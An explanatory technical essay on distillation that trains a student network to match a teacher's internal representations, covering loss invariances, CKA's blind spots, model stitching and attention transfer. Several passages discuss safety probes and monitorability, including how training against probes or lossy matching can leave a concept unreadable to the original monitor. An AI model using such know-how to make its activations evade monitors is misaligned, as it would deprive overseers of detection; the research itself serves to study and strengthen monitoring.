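# Training a model to match another model's internal representations: effects on judgment, robustness, safety and interpretability

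## What it means to copy a model's internals

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and accurate, while the student is smaller and takes less computation to run. In basic output distillation, the student learns from the teacher's answers. Internal matching also trains the student to make the numbers it computes on the way to an answer resemble the teacher's. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by what the student copies: final outputs, features from intermediate layers, or similarities between items such as examples or classes.

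### Layers, activations and attention

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. These lists, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. If a network processes ten thousand pictures, one layer's activations give ten thousand points in a space with many dimensions. The layer's representation is the arrangement of those points, meaning which pictures land close together and which far apart.

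In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) used ViT-L, a large Vision Transformer, to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet-1K dataset. ViT-L cuts a photograph into small patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through 24 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

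An attention block computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted average of all the values. An attention map is the grid of these weights, with a row for each receiving token and a column for each source. For example, a patch showing a dog's ear might draw mostly on the patches showing its muzzle. The map records the weights but not the values they are applied to. ViT-L has 16 attention heads per layer working in parallel, each with its own map, and Li and colleagues put the total at about 10 million attention weights for a single image.

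The language model here is Gaperon, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes as a transformer with 32 layers that represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Its tokens are words or pieces of words. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole text. A final linear step, the unembedding, converts the vector at that position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

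Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a token's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to through linear projections. The paper draws two conclusions that matter for copying. First, which tokens an attention head moves information from is completely separable from what information it moves, so in principle one can copy the former without the latter. Second, the stream has no preferred set of axes. Rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, changes the individual numbers but leaves the model's behavior exactly the same.

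### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image networks. A linear probe multiplies one layer's activations by a matrix, adds a constant, and turns the result into class probabilities. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, and they blocked the probe's error signal from flowing back into the model so that training the probe would not change the model.

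Training a probe on a language model works in much the same way. Researchers collect requests labelled harmful or harmless, run each one through the model, save the activations at a middle layer, and fit the probe to predict the label from them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this for requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini, its flagship language model. A probe adds little computation because the model already produces the activations, whereas using a second language model as a monitor could double the computation.

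A working probe shows that a concept can be read at some layer. The glossary in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that this evidence is correlational, so it does not show that the model uses the concept.

### Copying answers, and reasons to go further in

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named output distillation and gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They started from the fact that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. A good classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". A student that learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities also learns which things resemble which, information that the label "BMW" doesn't contain.

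Such probabilities are often too small to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues divide the teacher's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities: qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). Suppose the raw scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the truck gets about 0.25% and the carrot less than 0.005%. At T = 4 they get roughly 17% and 6%, which are large enough for the student to learn from. The student trains at the same high temperature and uses T = 1 afterwards. With language models, developers can distill from next-token probabilities in this way or train the student on text the teacher has written, which gives the student much less information per token.

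So why bother with the internals at all?

One reason to match internals is that they provide more signal per example. ViT-L's output for a photograph is 1,000 numbers, while its attention maps contain some 10 million. The raw count overstates the advantage, since many of those numbers are surely redundant. The gap is also smaller for language models. Gaperon has about 131,000 residual-stream numbers per token (32 × 4,096), but its output already has an entry for every item in the vocabulary. The gap is enormous when the student sees only sampled text instead of those full outputs.

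Another reason is that the teacher may have learned a different task from the student's. Li and colleagues used a teacher trained to reconstruct images. Its outputs are useless as targets for a student learning to classify objects, but the student can still copy its attention maps, which are not tied to reconstruction in the same way.

People also hope that copying internals will make training faster or easier. In ordinary training, the error signal reaches an early layer only after passing back through every later one. A target in the middle of the network gives the early layers a more direct signal. Mansourian and colleagues add that final outputs alone can be hard for a student to learn from when its architecture differs from the teacher's.

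### Three things to copy

The most literal option is to copy feature vectors, which means training the student so that its activations at a chosen layer are close to the teacher's for each input. The two vectors often differ in length, so a small trainable map called a projector first converts the student's activations to the teacher's dimensions. Papers in this area often call the result "representation alignment", where "alignment" refers to geometry and not to human values.

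A looser option is to copy relations among inputs. Park, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation*, borrowed the idea from structural linguistics, in which a sign has meaning only through its relations to other signs. If the teacher places two photographs close together and a third far away, the student should too, wherever in its own space it puts them. The method matches distances between pairs, scaled by the average distance in the batch, and angles among triples. Each distance or angle is a single number regardless of the vectors' length, so the method needs no projector. Because relations do not determine individual values, Park and colleagues advise against relying on these losses alone at a layer where the values themselves matter, such as a classifier's output.

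The last option is to copy routing, which means matching the teacher's attention maps. The student learns from the teacher where each token should draw information from, but learns on its own what that information should be.

### From hints to attention maps

Internal matching is as old as the modern form of distillation. *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas and colleagues, 2014) built on an early version of the work by Hinton and colleagues, which is why it carries the earlier date. Romero and colleagues wanted students that were thinner but deeper than the teacher, and deep networks were hard to train. To help, they chose a "guided" layer in the student and trained it to predict a "hint", the output of one of the teacher's hidden layers, through a regressor, an early form of today's projector. They first trained the student only up to the guided layer to match the hint, then trained the whole network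 by output distillation. In one experiment, the student's 11th layer imitated the teacher's 2nd. They also warned of a trade-off, since a guided layer placed deeper in the student leaves it less flexibility and can constrain it too much.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, aimed for shallower students, partly because thin, deep networks are hard to run in parallel. They worked with convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and have no attention maps in the transformer sense. They used "attention" to mean a heat map of where a layer's activation is strong. Each layer has many feature planes, which are grids laid over the image. To make the map, they summed the absolute values (or their squares) across the planes at each location. They trained the student to reproduce the teacher's map, after rescaling. They also tried a version based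 on how sensitive the output was to each part of the input.

"Attention map" can mean either a heat map that summarises the strength of features or, in a transformer, a record of which tokens draw on which. Results about one do not automatically apply to the other.

### Two questions, and how to measure the answers

Does a student that matches a teacher's internals also acquire the teacher's judgment, robustness and safety behaviour? And does training on a model's internals make them less useful for interpretability? Researchers have tested the first question mostly on image models. Much of the evidence on the second comes from a related practice, training a model to lower a probe's score rather than to match a teacher's activations, which some safety researchers warn against.

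Agreement with human judgments is the share of cases in which a model's choice matches people's. In a typical task, the model and people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Agreement differs from accuracy because there may be no correct answer and people disagree with each other.

Accuracy under distribution shift is accuracy on inputs unlike the training data, such as sketches given to a classifier that learned from photographs. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a related measure, the consensus score, which is how often the student and teacher give such images the same label, so a student can score well by repeating the teacher's mistakes.

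Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. To test whether a student inherits its teacher's vulnerability to such attacks, Ojha and colleagues craft images to fool the teacher, keep the ones that succeed, and count how many also fool the student. They compare this count with the count for a student trained without a teacher. A low count is weak evidence of robustness, because the images were not designed to fool the student.

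The usual safety measure for language models is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on this measure, so a fair test also counts refusals of harmless requests. Harmful and harmless requests can be hard to tell apart. In cybersecurity, Kramár and colleagues point out, requests for help with an attack look very much like the ordinary requests of people defending a network. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, so a student model might copy one without the other.

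Monitorability is how well a stated kind of reader can still detect a concept or behaviour in a model. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful example above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreement hides in the words "stated kind of reader". Fel and colleagues, of the interpretability company Goodfire, separate five levels by how much of the original monitor may change after training:

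| Level | Reader |
|---|---|
| L1 | The original linear probe, unchanged |
| L2 | A new linear probe, same layer |
| L3 | A new nonlinear probe, same layer |
| L4 | A probe at a different layer |
| L5 | A different model that examines inputs or outputs |

A concept can fail L1 and pass L2. The information has then shifted so that the old probe no longer works, which is inconvenient for whoever runs the monitor, but the concept is not lost. L5 does not measure whether the trained model's own activations are readable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses L2. It fits a linear probe from scratch to each changed model and measures the probe's AUROC on 250 unseen examples per class.

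The same word also applies to models that write out their reasoning before answering. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) examines whether the written reasoning would expose a dangerous action to a human reader. It distinguishes this from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used.

### Why internals might carry more than answers, and why they might not

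The case for copying a model's internals starts from information theory. Alain and Bengio observe that a layer can keep or discard the information about the input that it receives from the previous layer, but cannot add to it. A middle layer therefore holds at least as much information about a photograph as the final answer does, and usually far more.

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that similar internals are enough for similar function. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the task that the other does. If they are similar for a fine-grained task, such as naming the breed of a dog, they must also be similar for any coarser task whose answer follows from it, such as telling dogs from cats. The most fine-grained task is reconstructing the input, so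 representations that are similar for that task are similar for every task whose answer the input determines. Similar internals are not necessary for similar function, though, since two models can discard different irrelevant details and still agree on the answers.

The theorem assumes perfect readouts, which can extract everything the representation contains. This assumption matters a great deal in practice because a real student has its own later layers, which may do something quite different with the same representation. Ojha and colleagues make this point about hints, where matching a middle layer leaves the rest of the student unconstrained.

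*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) supports the doubters by showing mathematically that a network's internal representations and its function can each change without the other. A network with two linear layers computes W₂W₁x from an input x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. The hidden activations can still change drastically, since Q may stretch some directions and shrink others, which alters which inputs lie close together. Braun and colleagues illustrate this by arranging the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still solves its task. Conversely, changing W₂ while keeping W₁ produces a different function with identical hidden activations. This does not contradict Almudévar and Ortega, who assume an ideal readout, whereas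 Braun and colleagues let the readout vary.

They also prove that robustness to noise in the weights forces the hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task, while good generalization and robustness to noisy inputs do not. The proofs cover networks far simpler than ViT-L or Gaperon, and real training does not pick solutions at random. Still, the proofs mean that a teacher's robustness is not guaranteed to be visible in the activations a student copies.

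A model may also encode information that it doesn't use. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés, which may represent an applicant's gender without basing its score on it. A student could reproduce that representation faithfully but use it to discriminate.

Whether two representations match depends on how they are compared, so a training loss corrects only the differences it measures. Almudévar and Ortega show that two representations can look different under a rigid comparison, such as one that permits only rotations, and identical under a more flexible one.

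## The loss functions and what each leaves free

An internal-matching loss ignores certain changes, called its invariances, so it does not stop the student from making them. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts more than thirty similarity measures by their invariances, and losses can be sorted the same way.

Four kinds of change to the activations matter most here. A rotation, which here includes reflections, turns all the activations together. A rescaling multiplies every activation by the same number. A shift adds the same vector to every activation. An uneven stretch scales the activations more along some directions than others.

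| Loss | Rotation | Rescaling | Shift | Uneven stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no projector | penalized | penalized | penalized | penalized |
| Squared error, linear projector | free | free | free if the projector adds a constant | free |
| Cosine, no projector | penalized | free | penalized | penalized |
| Difference of inner products | free | penalized | penalized | penalized |
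| Scaled distances and angles | free | free | free | penalized |
| Linear CKA | free | free | free | penalized |

Contrastive losses and attention losses don't fit this grid, so they get their own treatment below.

A small example with three inputs and a two-dimensional layer illustrates all of these losses. The teacher's activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The student's are the same points rotated by 90 degrees: (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Whether this student counts as a perfect copy or a bad one depends entirely on the loss.

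### Squared error through a projector

The hint loss that Romero and colleagues used in FitNets is

L = ½ ‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

where u(x) is the teacher's activation for input x, v(x) is the student's, and r is the regressor, or projector. Drop r and the student has to reproduce every number on the teacher's own axes. In the example, the squared distances between matching points are 2, 2 and 4, so the mean squared error is 8/3. By this standard the copy is poor. Now add a linear projector. It can learn to turn the plane back by 90 degrees, and the error falls to 0.

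The student itself is still rotated, though, which matters when reusing a probe. Suppose a probe that reads the first coordinate gives three inputs scores of 1, 0 and −1 on the teacher. The same probe gives them scores of 0, −1 and 1 on the student, so the input that ranked last now ranks first. If only the first input is harmful, the probe's AUROC drops from 1 to 0.5. A probe refitted to read the student's second coordinate would give the original scores.

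A linear projector can undo much more than rotations. Suppose the student keeps the teacher's axes but multiplies the first coordinate by 10, giving (10, 0), (0, 1) and (−10, −1). The projector divides that coordinate by 10 and the error is again 0, even though the student's geometry differs from the teacher's. In the teacher, the second input is clearly closer to the first than to the third (distances of 1.41 and 2.24). In the student, it is about equally far from both (10.05 and 10.20). This difference would affect any method that relies on nearest neighbours.

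Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment*, prove that when the student's activations use all their dimensions, zero projector loss guarantees that student and teacher have the same inner products between inputs only if the projector is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them. Ordinary training doesn't require the projector to be orthogonal.

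Zero loss guarantees that anything a linear probe can read in the teacher's activations is also linearly readable in the student's. If the rows of X and Y are the teacher's and student's activations and P is the projector, zero loss means that YP = X, so a teacher probe with weights w becomes a student probe with weights Pw. Converting the probe requires the projector, which is not part of the finished student. The guarantee also runs only from teacher to student, because the projector can give some of the student's dimensions zero weight, and the student may then store anything in them.

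The guarantee weakens when data is scarce. Klabunde and colleagues cite an objection by Kornblith and colleagues to similarity measures that ignore all invertible linear maps. If a layer has more dimensions than there are inputs, such a measure treats all full-rank representations as equivalent. Similarly, a projector fitted to 256 inputs with 4,096 dimensions each could reach zero error from almost any student, including an untrained one. One projector is normally fitted to a whole dataset, so this is mostly a problem when the dataset is small.

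The projector's form also affects what the loss leaves free. For convolutional layers, Romero and colleagues used a convolutional regressor because a fully connected one would be too large. If both layers produce 16 × 16 grids with 64 channels, a fully connected regressor needs about 268 million weights, while their convolutional one needs 4,096. A convolutional regressor of that size can mix channels at each location but can't move information between locations, so the student has to keep the teacher's spatial layout.

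The projector is better placed on the student's side. If a trainable map instead reduced the teacher's activations to the student's size, the map and the student could both output zeros and get a perfect score.

### Cosine and contrastive matching

Cosine matching compares directions and ignores lengths:

L = 1 − (xᵢ · yᵢ) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the teacher's and student's vectors for input i. Bhattarai and colleagues list DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, among the systems trained this way. The loss ignores vector length, so the student's vectors can be scaled differently for every input, which allows more freedom than the single rescaling in the table. If the lengths of the teacher's vectors encoded its certainty, this loss would not train the student to copy them. The loss still penalizes rotations. In the running example, every student vector is at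 right angles to its target, so the loss is 1 for all three inputs. A linear projector placed before the loss can undo the rotation, which is then no longer penalized.

Contrastive representation distillation turns copying into a recognition task. Given the student's vector for one input, the loss asks how easily it picks out the teacher's vector for that input from among the teacher's vectors for others. A common form is

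L = −log [ exp(yᵢ · xᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(yᵢ · xⱼ / τ) ]

where τ is a temperature, and trainable maps usually bring both sides to a shared size first. The sum runs over the right answer and the decoys.

This loss depends mostly on whether the right match outscores the decoys. Suppose the right match scores 5 and two decoys score 0 each. The loss is about 0.013, against 1.10 for a blind guess among three. If one decoy's score drops to −5, the student has placed that decoy somewhere quite different, but the loss only falls to about 0.007. Adding the same amount to all the scores for one input doesn't change the loss. So a student can do very well while getting the relations among the other inputs wrong, especially when the decoys are easy to tell from the right match. The choice of decoys therefore strongly affects what the student learns. A student that only ever has to tell dogs from lorries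 gets little pressure to copy how the teacher arranges breeds of dog.

### Matching relations, and linear CKA

Relational losses compare one table of similarities with another. Klabunde and colleagues write the general form as Σᵢⱼ ℓ(Sᵢⱼ, S′ᵢⱼ), where S and S′ hold the similarity of every pair of inputs in the two models and ℓ penalizes the differences. The simplest choice of similarity is the inner product, which gives

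L = ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖²_F

The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. In both models of the running example, the first two inputs have an inner product of 0 with each other, and each has an inner product of −1 with the third, so the loss is 0 without a projector. The distance and angle losses of Park and colleagues, from the previous section, also let the student shift and rescale its representations.

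At zero loss, matching inner products is stricter than matching through a projector. It fixes all the lengths, distances and angles, and it leaves no spare dimensions in which a wider student could store something else, because extra content would change the inner products. Bhattarai and colleagues favour a close relative, the Procrustes distance, which finds the best rotation Q and measures what error remains:

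D = min over Q of ‖YQ − X‖_F

This is a projector with permission to turn but not to stretch. They prove that it reaches zero exactly when the inner products match.

Linear CKA, for centered kernel alignment, is the most common of these scores. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

and the training loss is usually 1 − CKA. Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly one student dimension varies together with one teacher dimension. For the rotated student those entries are −1, −2, 2 and 1, whose squares add up to 10. Both norms in the denominator are √10, so CKA is exactly 1. Stretching the first coordinate by 10, which the projector forgave completely, lowers CKA to about 0.80.

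The score is computed from a batch of inputs, and small batches distort it. Klabunde and colleagues cite work recommending a debiased estimator, especially when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) trains with such an estimator, which leaves out each image's similarity to itself so that only the structure between images counts. The absolute CKA value also depends on the dataset, so *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) reports only changes in CKA within a fixed dataset.

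### How CKA can be nearly perfect with a concept missing

Leaving rotation free is fairly harmless, since a new probe can undo it. CKA has a worse problem, which appears even at scores below 1.

Suppose the teacher's activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, with variances of 100 and 1. The student copies the first direction exactly and drops the second. Then ‖YᵀX‖²_F is proportional to 100² = 10,000, ‖YᵀY‖_F to 100, and ‖XᵀX‖_F to √(100² + 1²) ≈ 100.005. CKA is 10,000 / (100 × 100.005), or about 0.99995. If the teacher encoded whether a request is harmful in the second direction, neither the original probe nor a new one can recover that information from this layer of the student. The guarantee of similar function that Almudévar and Ortega proved also no longer applies, since the student lacks some of the teacher's information.

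This happens because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives this for a slightly different case, in which random noise of equal variance replaces one direction. CKA is then roughly the sum of the squared variances of the remaining directions, divided by the sum for all directions. In the example, that gives about 0.9999.

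Because CKA weights each direction by its squared variance, it can be high even when the student misses most of the teacher's variance. If the teacher has one direction with variance 100 and a thousand with variance 1 each, a student that copies only the large one loses 91% of the total variance but still has a CKA of about 0.95.

Other losses penalize the missing direction only slightly more. In the two-direction example, squared error gives it a weight of 1 part in 101. Cloos and colleagues also use an angular version of the Procrustes distance, rescaled so that 1 means identical, on which the student scores about 0.94. None of these losses accounts for the small direction's importance. A student narrower than its teacher has to drop some directions, and minimizing squared error drops those with the least variance first.

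*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that directions with small variance can still matter for the task. The researchers joined pairs of trained image networks through a linear map restricted to 4, 8 or 16 directions. A map trained to keep the classifications right clearly outperformed the map with the lowest squared error for the same number of directions.

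### Matching attention maps

An attention loss compares attention maps row by row. Each row is a probability distribution, so the natural measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Aᵢⱼ is the weight with which the teacher's token i reads from token j, and Bᵢⱼ is the student's,

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log(Aᵢⱼ / Bᵢⱼ)

summed over the heads and layers being matched. Cross-entropy, −Σ Aᵢⱼ log Bᵢⱼ, differs from this only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, so the two train the student identically.

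Matching attention maps requires no projector, because the size of a map depends on the number of tokens and not on the width of the vectors. However, both models must split the input into the same tokens, and the designer must decide which student head to match with which teacher head.

At zero loss, the student can still use any value vectors and any feed-forward blocks. Its queries and keys can also vary, because the attention weights depend only on the products of queries with keys. The student can therefore multiply all its queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in its keys. It can also add a constant to all the scores in a row, since the conversion to probabilities cancels it.

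The loss barely penalizes errors in small attention weights. Suppose a token in the teacher puts 98% of its attention on one token and 2% on another, and the student cuts the 2% to 0.2%. The divergence is about 0.03, compared with roughly 0.6 for a student that splits its attention evenly. Yet the second token can contribute more to the result than the first if its value vector is long enough. The loss doesn't account for this because it is computed without the value vectors. Copying the attention maps alone can still work surprisingly well in image models, as the next section describes.

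### What happens when researchers optimize the scores

The two-direction example is artificial, so real training may not have the same problem. Cloos and colleagues tested a similar question, using five datasets of electrode recordings from monkeys as targets. They started from random noise and adjusted it step by step, with its similarity score against the recordings as the objective. Along the way they checked whether a simple classifier could decode details of the experiment from the adjusted data, such as whether the animal was supposed to attend to the colour or the motion of some dots.

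On one dataset, the context was still harder to decode than in the real recordings even after optimizing CKA almost to 1. The optimization learned the highest-variance direction first, and it learned lower-variance directions much later with CKA than with the Procrustes score. The Procrustes score needed for comparable decoding also varied, with 0.5 being enough on one dataset and another needing more than 0.8. When pairs of scores were optimized together on one dataset, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

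These were standalone arrays of numbers, not students with weights and a task. A real student also trains on labels or on the teacher's outputs, which creates pressure to keep small directions that the task needs, but no pressure to keep a concept that the task never uses.

It is also just as easy to lower a similarity score while barely changing what a network does. Csiszárik and colleagues took a trained image network, inserted a linear layer that initially left its input unchanged, and trained that layer to lower the CKA between its input and output while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of about 0.92 for linked pairs of separately trained networks, and accuracy barely changed. Braun and colleagues describe simpler changes that preserve a network's function exactly, such as adding neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero, which alter the layer's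 geometry but not the network's output. A teacher could have such neurons, and a student trained with squared error would use capacity to copy them.

Klabunde and colleagues collect further cases. Davari and colleagues started with two identical representations and moved a single input's activation far away in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero because one very distant point dominates the sums used to compute it, although the classes remained just as separable. Ding and colleagues removed principal components, the directions of greatest variance, from trained models' representations, and CKA remained high after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent. The Procrustes distance tracked accuracy better in their tests. But a later benchmark of more than twenty measures, covering images, text and graphs, found that no measure was consistently best.

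Csiszárik and colleagues also give a principled reason not to use CKA for matching. CKA gives a perfect solution and any rotation of it the same score, but a trained network's later layers need their input in one particular orientation. This objection is decisive when the later layers are frozen, but much weaker in distillation, where the student's later layers can still learn to use whatever orientation the earlier ones produce.

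Bhattarai and colleagues tested CKA and Procrustes on language models under those more forgiving conditions. They distilled a large BERT into a smaller one on three classification tasks. The student performed very poorly when trained with the internal loss alone. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, it scored 10.7 with CKA and 11.9 with Procrustes, against 51.0 for ordinary training on labels. The internal loss does not train the layers above the matched one, so these results, which they call "disastrous", are expected. Training with both labels and output distillation gave 51.5. Adding CKA raised the score to 52.0, and adding Procrustes instead raised it to 55.0.

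The stricter loss helped on small classification tasks, but the evidence for it is weaker on instruction following. The instruction-following experiment used OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, as the teacher and a model with 1.3 billion as the student. Students trained with CKA, Procrustes and inner products scored within about 0.1 points of each other on all three test sets. They all outscored two output-distillation baselines, by up to two points, though another group had trained the baseline models. If preserving the teacher's exact geometry were very important for following instructions, the gap between CKA and Procrustes would probably be wider.

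### Does copying outputs copy internals anyway?

Output distillation has invariances of its own, and *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) works out what they are at the last layer. Write a model's output as Wφ(x), where φ(x) is the final activation and W the readout matrix. If student and teacher give identical outputs, then for every pair of inputs x and x′

φₛ(x)ᵀ WₛᵀWₛ φₛ(x′) = φₜ(x)ᵀ WₜᵀWₜ φₜ(x′)

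with s for the student and t for the teacher. Equal outputs therefore fix the similarities only as seen through the readout. The student may do what it likes in directions that W ignores, and may stretch the others as long as W compensates. Even so, the paper observes that the features of distilled students do align with the teacher's, and it leaves the reason open.

The mathematics permits solutions that training rarely produces in real networks, and this gap recurs throughout the subject. Braun and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a built-in bias toward simpler solutions, which would explain the gap. Relying on that bias would be risky once a loss rewards something else, such as a low probe score.

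### Model stitching

A different approach is to skip the geometry and test whether one network can use another's activations. Csiszárik and colleagues cut two trained networks at the same layer and joined the bottom of the first to the top of the second:

F(x) = T₂(S(R₁(x)))

R₁ is the first network up to the cut, T₂ is the second network after it, and S is a small map called the stitching layer, the only part that is trained. If the hybrid works about as well as the second network alone, the first network's representation contains the information T₂ requires, in a form a simple map can translate.

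The stitching layer S is a projector, so their comparison of two ways to train it is very relevant to distillation. Direct matching minimized the squared error between activations, as a hint loss does, while task matching minimized the error in the hybrid's final answers. With image networks that shared an architecture but started from different random weights, task matching came close to full accuracy at most layers. Direct matching often did well too, but accuracy collapsed at several layers. As task training improved the hybrid's answers, the fit to the second network's activations got worse. The same amount of squared error can have little effect in one direction and greatly reduce accuracy in another, depending on how the later layers process it.

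Stitching can overstate how similar two models are, however. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained an image classifier on pictures with one added pixel whose colour indicated the class. On ordinary pictures this classifier did barely better than chance. Yet when they stitched its lower layers to the upper layers of a normal classifier and tested the hybrid on pictures with the pixel, the usual method rated the two classifiers as highly similar in the deep layers. The stitching layer only had to learn to map the representation of a pixel colour to the representation of a class such as "cat".

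Their remedy is to replace each training picture with a synthetic one that leaves out what the first network ignores. They start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activation at the cut is almost the same as for the real picture. They then train the stitching layer on these synthetic inputs, with the second network's response to them as the target, and test it on real pictures. If the two networks rely on the same features, the second should respond to the synthetic input much as it does to the original. If the first relied on a pixel, the synthetic version of a cat picture may contain nothing the second network would classify as a cat, and the stitching layer learns nothing useful. Under this test, the pixel classifier's similarity in the deep layers fell to chance.

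The result depends partly on the loss used to train the stitching layer. In a vision transformer, training the layer to match the second network's outputs gave the highest similarity but left more room for it to exploit cues that neither network had learned. Minimising squared error at the cut left the least room. Functional similarity has no ground truth, so the main evidence for the new scores is that they agree with intuition in cases like the coloured pixel. All the experiments used image classifiers.

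The same test would suit a distilled student. One could connect the student's lower layers to the teacher's upper layers, using the projector as the stitch, and check the answers on inputs that the student treats as identical. A student that had learned a shortcut could pass a CKA comparison on the training data but fail this test.

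## Attention transfer: copying where a model looks

Developers usually reuse a pretrained model by fine-tuning it, starting from all of its weights and training further on the new task. This carries over both the model's attention patterns and its features. Li and colleagues asked how much of the benefit comes from the attention patterns alone.

The question is answerable in transformers because only attention moves information between tokens. In convolutional networks, each filter gathers information from neighbouring locations and computes a feature from it in the same step, so the two operations are harder to separate.

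### Two ways to transfer the maps

In Attention Copy, a frozen teacher processes an image and computes an attention map for every head in every layer. A randomly initialized student with the same architecture then processes the same image. At each attention block, the student computes value vectors from its own features but averages them using the teacher's attention maps. The classification error trains the rest of the student. Both networks have to run even after training, so the method is more of an experiment than a practical tool.

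In Attention Distillation, the student computes its own queries, keys and maps. Its training loss is

L = L_task + λ · L_attention

where L_attention is the cross-entropy form of the attention loss from the previous section, and λ sets how strongly the student has to match. After training, the teacher is no longer needed. The best run used λ = 3, matched the first 18 of 24 layers, and lasted 200 epochs (passes through the training images). Each training step took about a third longer than in fine-tuning. Security researchers also use a form of attention distillation to remove backdoors, which a later section covers.

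The main teacher was the image-reconstructing model mentioned earlier, a ViT-L masked autoencoder (MAE) trained to fill in hidden patches of ImageNet photographs.

| Training method | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0 |
| Attention Copy | 85.1 |
| Attention Copy, maps from a fine-tuned teacher | 85.6 |
| Attention Distillation | 85.7 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.7 |
| Average of the distilled and fine-tuned models' predictions | 86.3 |

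Copying the teacher's attention maps closed 78% of the gap between training from scratch and fine-tuning, even though the student had to learn all its own features and the maps came from a different task. Distillation closed the gap completely. Li and colleagues think distillation did better because the student could depart from the teacher's maps where classification needed different ones. The result for the fine-tuned teacher fits that explanation, since its maps already suit classification.

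Attention Copy scored only 72.7 when the maps came from a teacher with random weights, so fixed maps don't help by themselves. Matching the MAE's features instead of its maps gave 81.3. The from-scratch score in that comparison was 79.7, not 83.0, so feature matching may have helped a little, but clearly much less than transferring attention. Features learned for filling in missing patches are probably a poor target for a classifier.

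The student does not seem to have simply relearned the teacher's features under the guidance of its maps. By CKA, the distilled student was no more similar to the fine-tuned model than a network trained from scratch was. CKA is unreliable, as the previous section explained, but averaging the two models' predictions also gained 0.6 points, and averaging helps when models make different mistakes. Most pairs of separately trained networks would gain something this way, so the result shows that the student is not a clone but not how different it is.

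### Which parts of the routing matter

Li and colleagues next copied only parts of the teacher's attention. Maps from later layers helped more than those from earlier layers, and copying the last 15 layers worked roughly as well as copying all 24. They infer that a Vision Transformer can learn good low-level features by itself if it is given the attention patterns for combining them. Copying more than 12 of the 16 attention heads added little further benefit.

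Distillation, however, scored slightly lower when it included the top three layers. With λ = 1, matching 21 layers gave 85.5 and matching all 24 gave 85.1, perhaps because the teacher's last few maps are specialised for reconstruction.

The useful information in the attention maps is specific to each image. Accuracy fell to 79.7% when every image received the same maps, averaged over many images, and to 79.9% when every patch within an image received the same attention weights. General patterns, such as attending to nearby patches, therefore can't account for the benefit.

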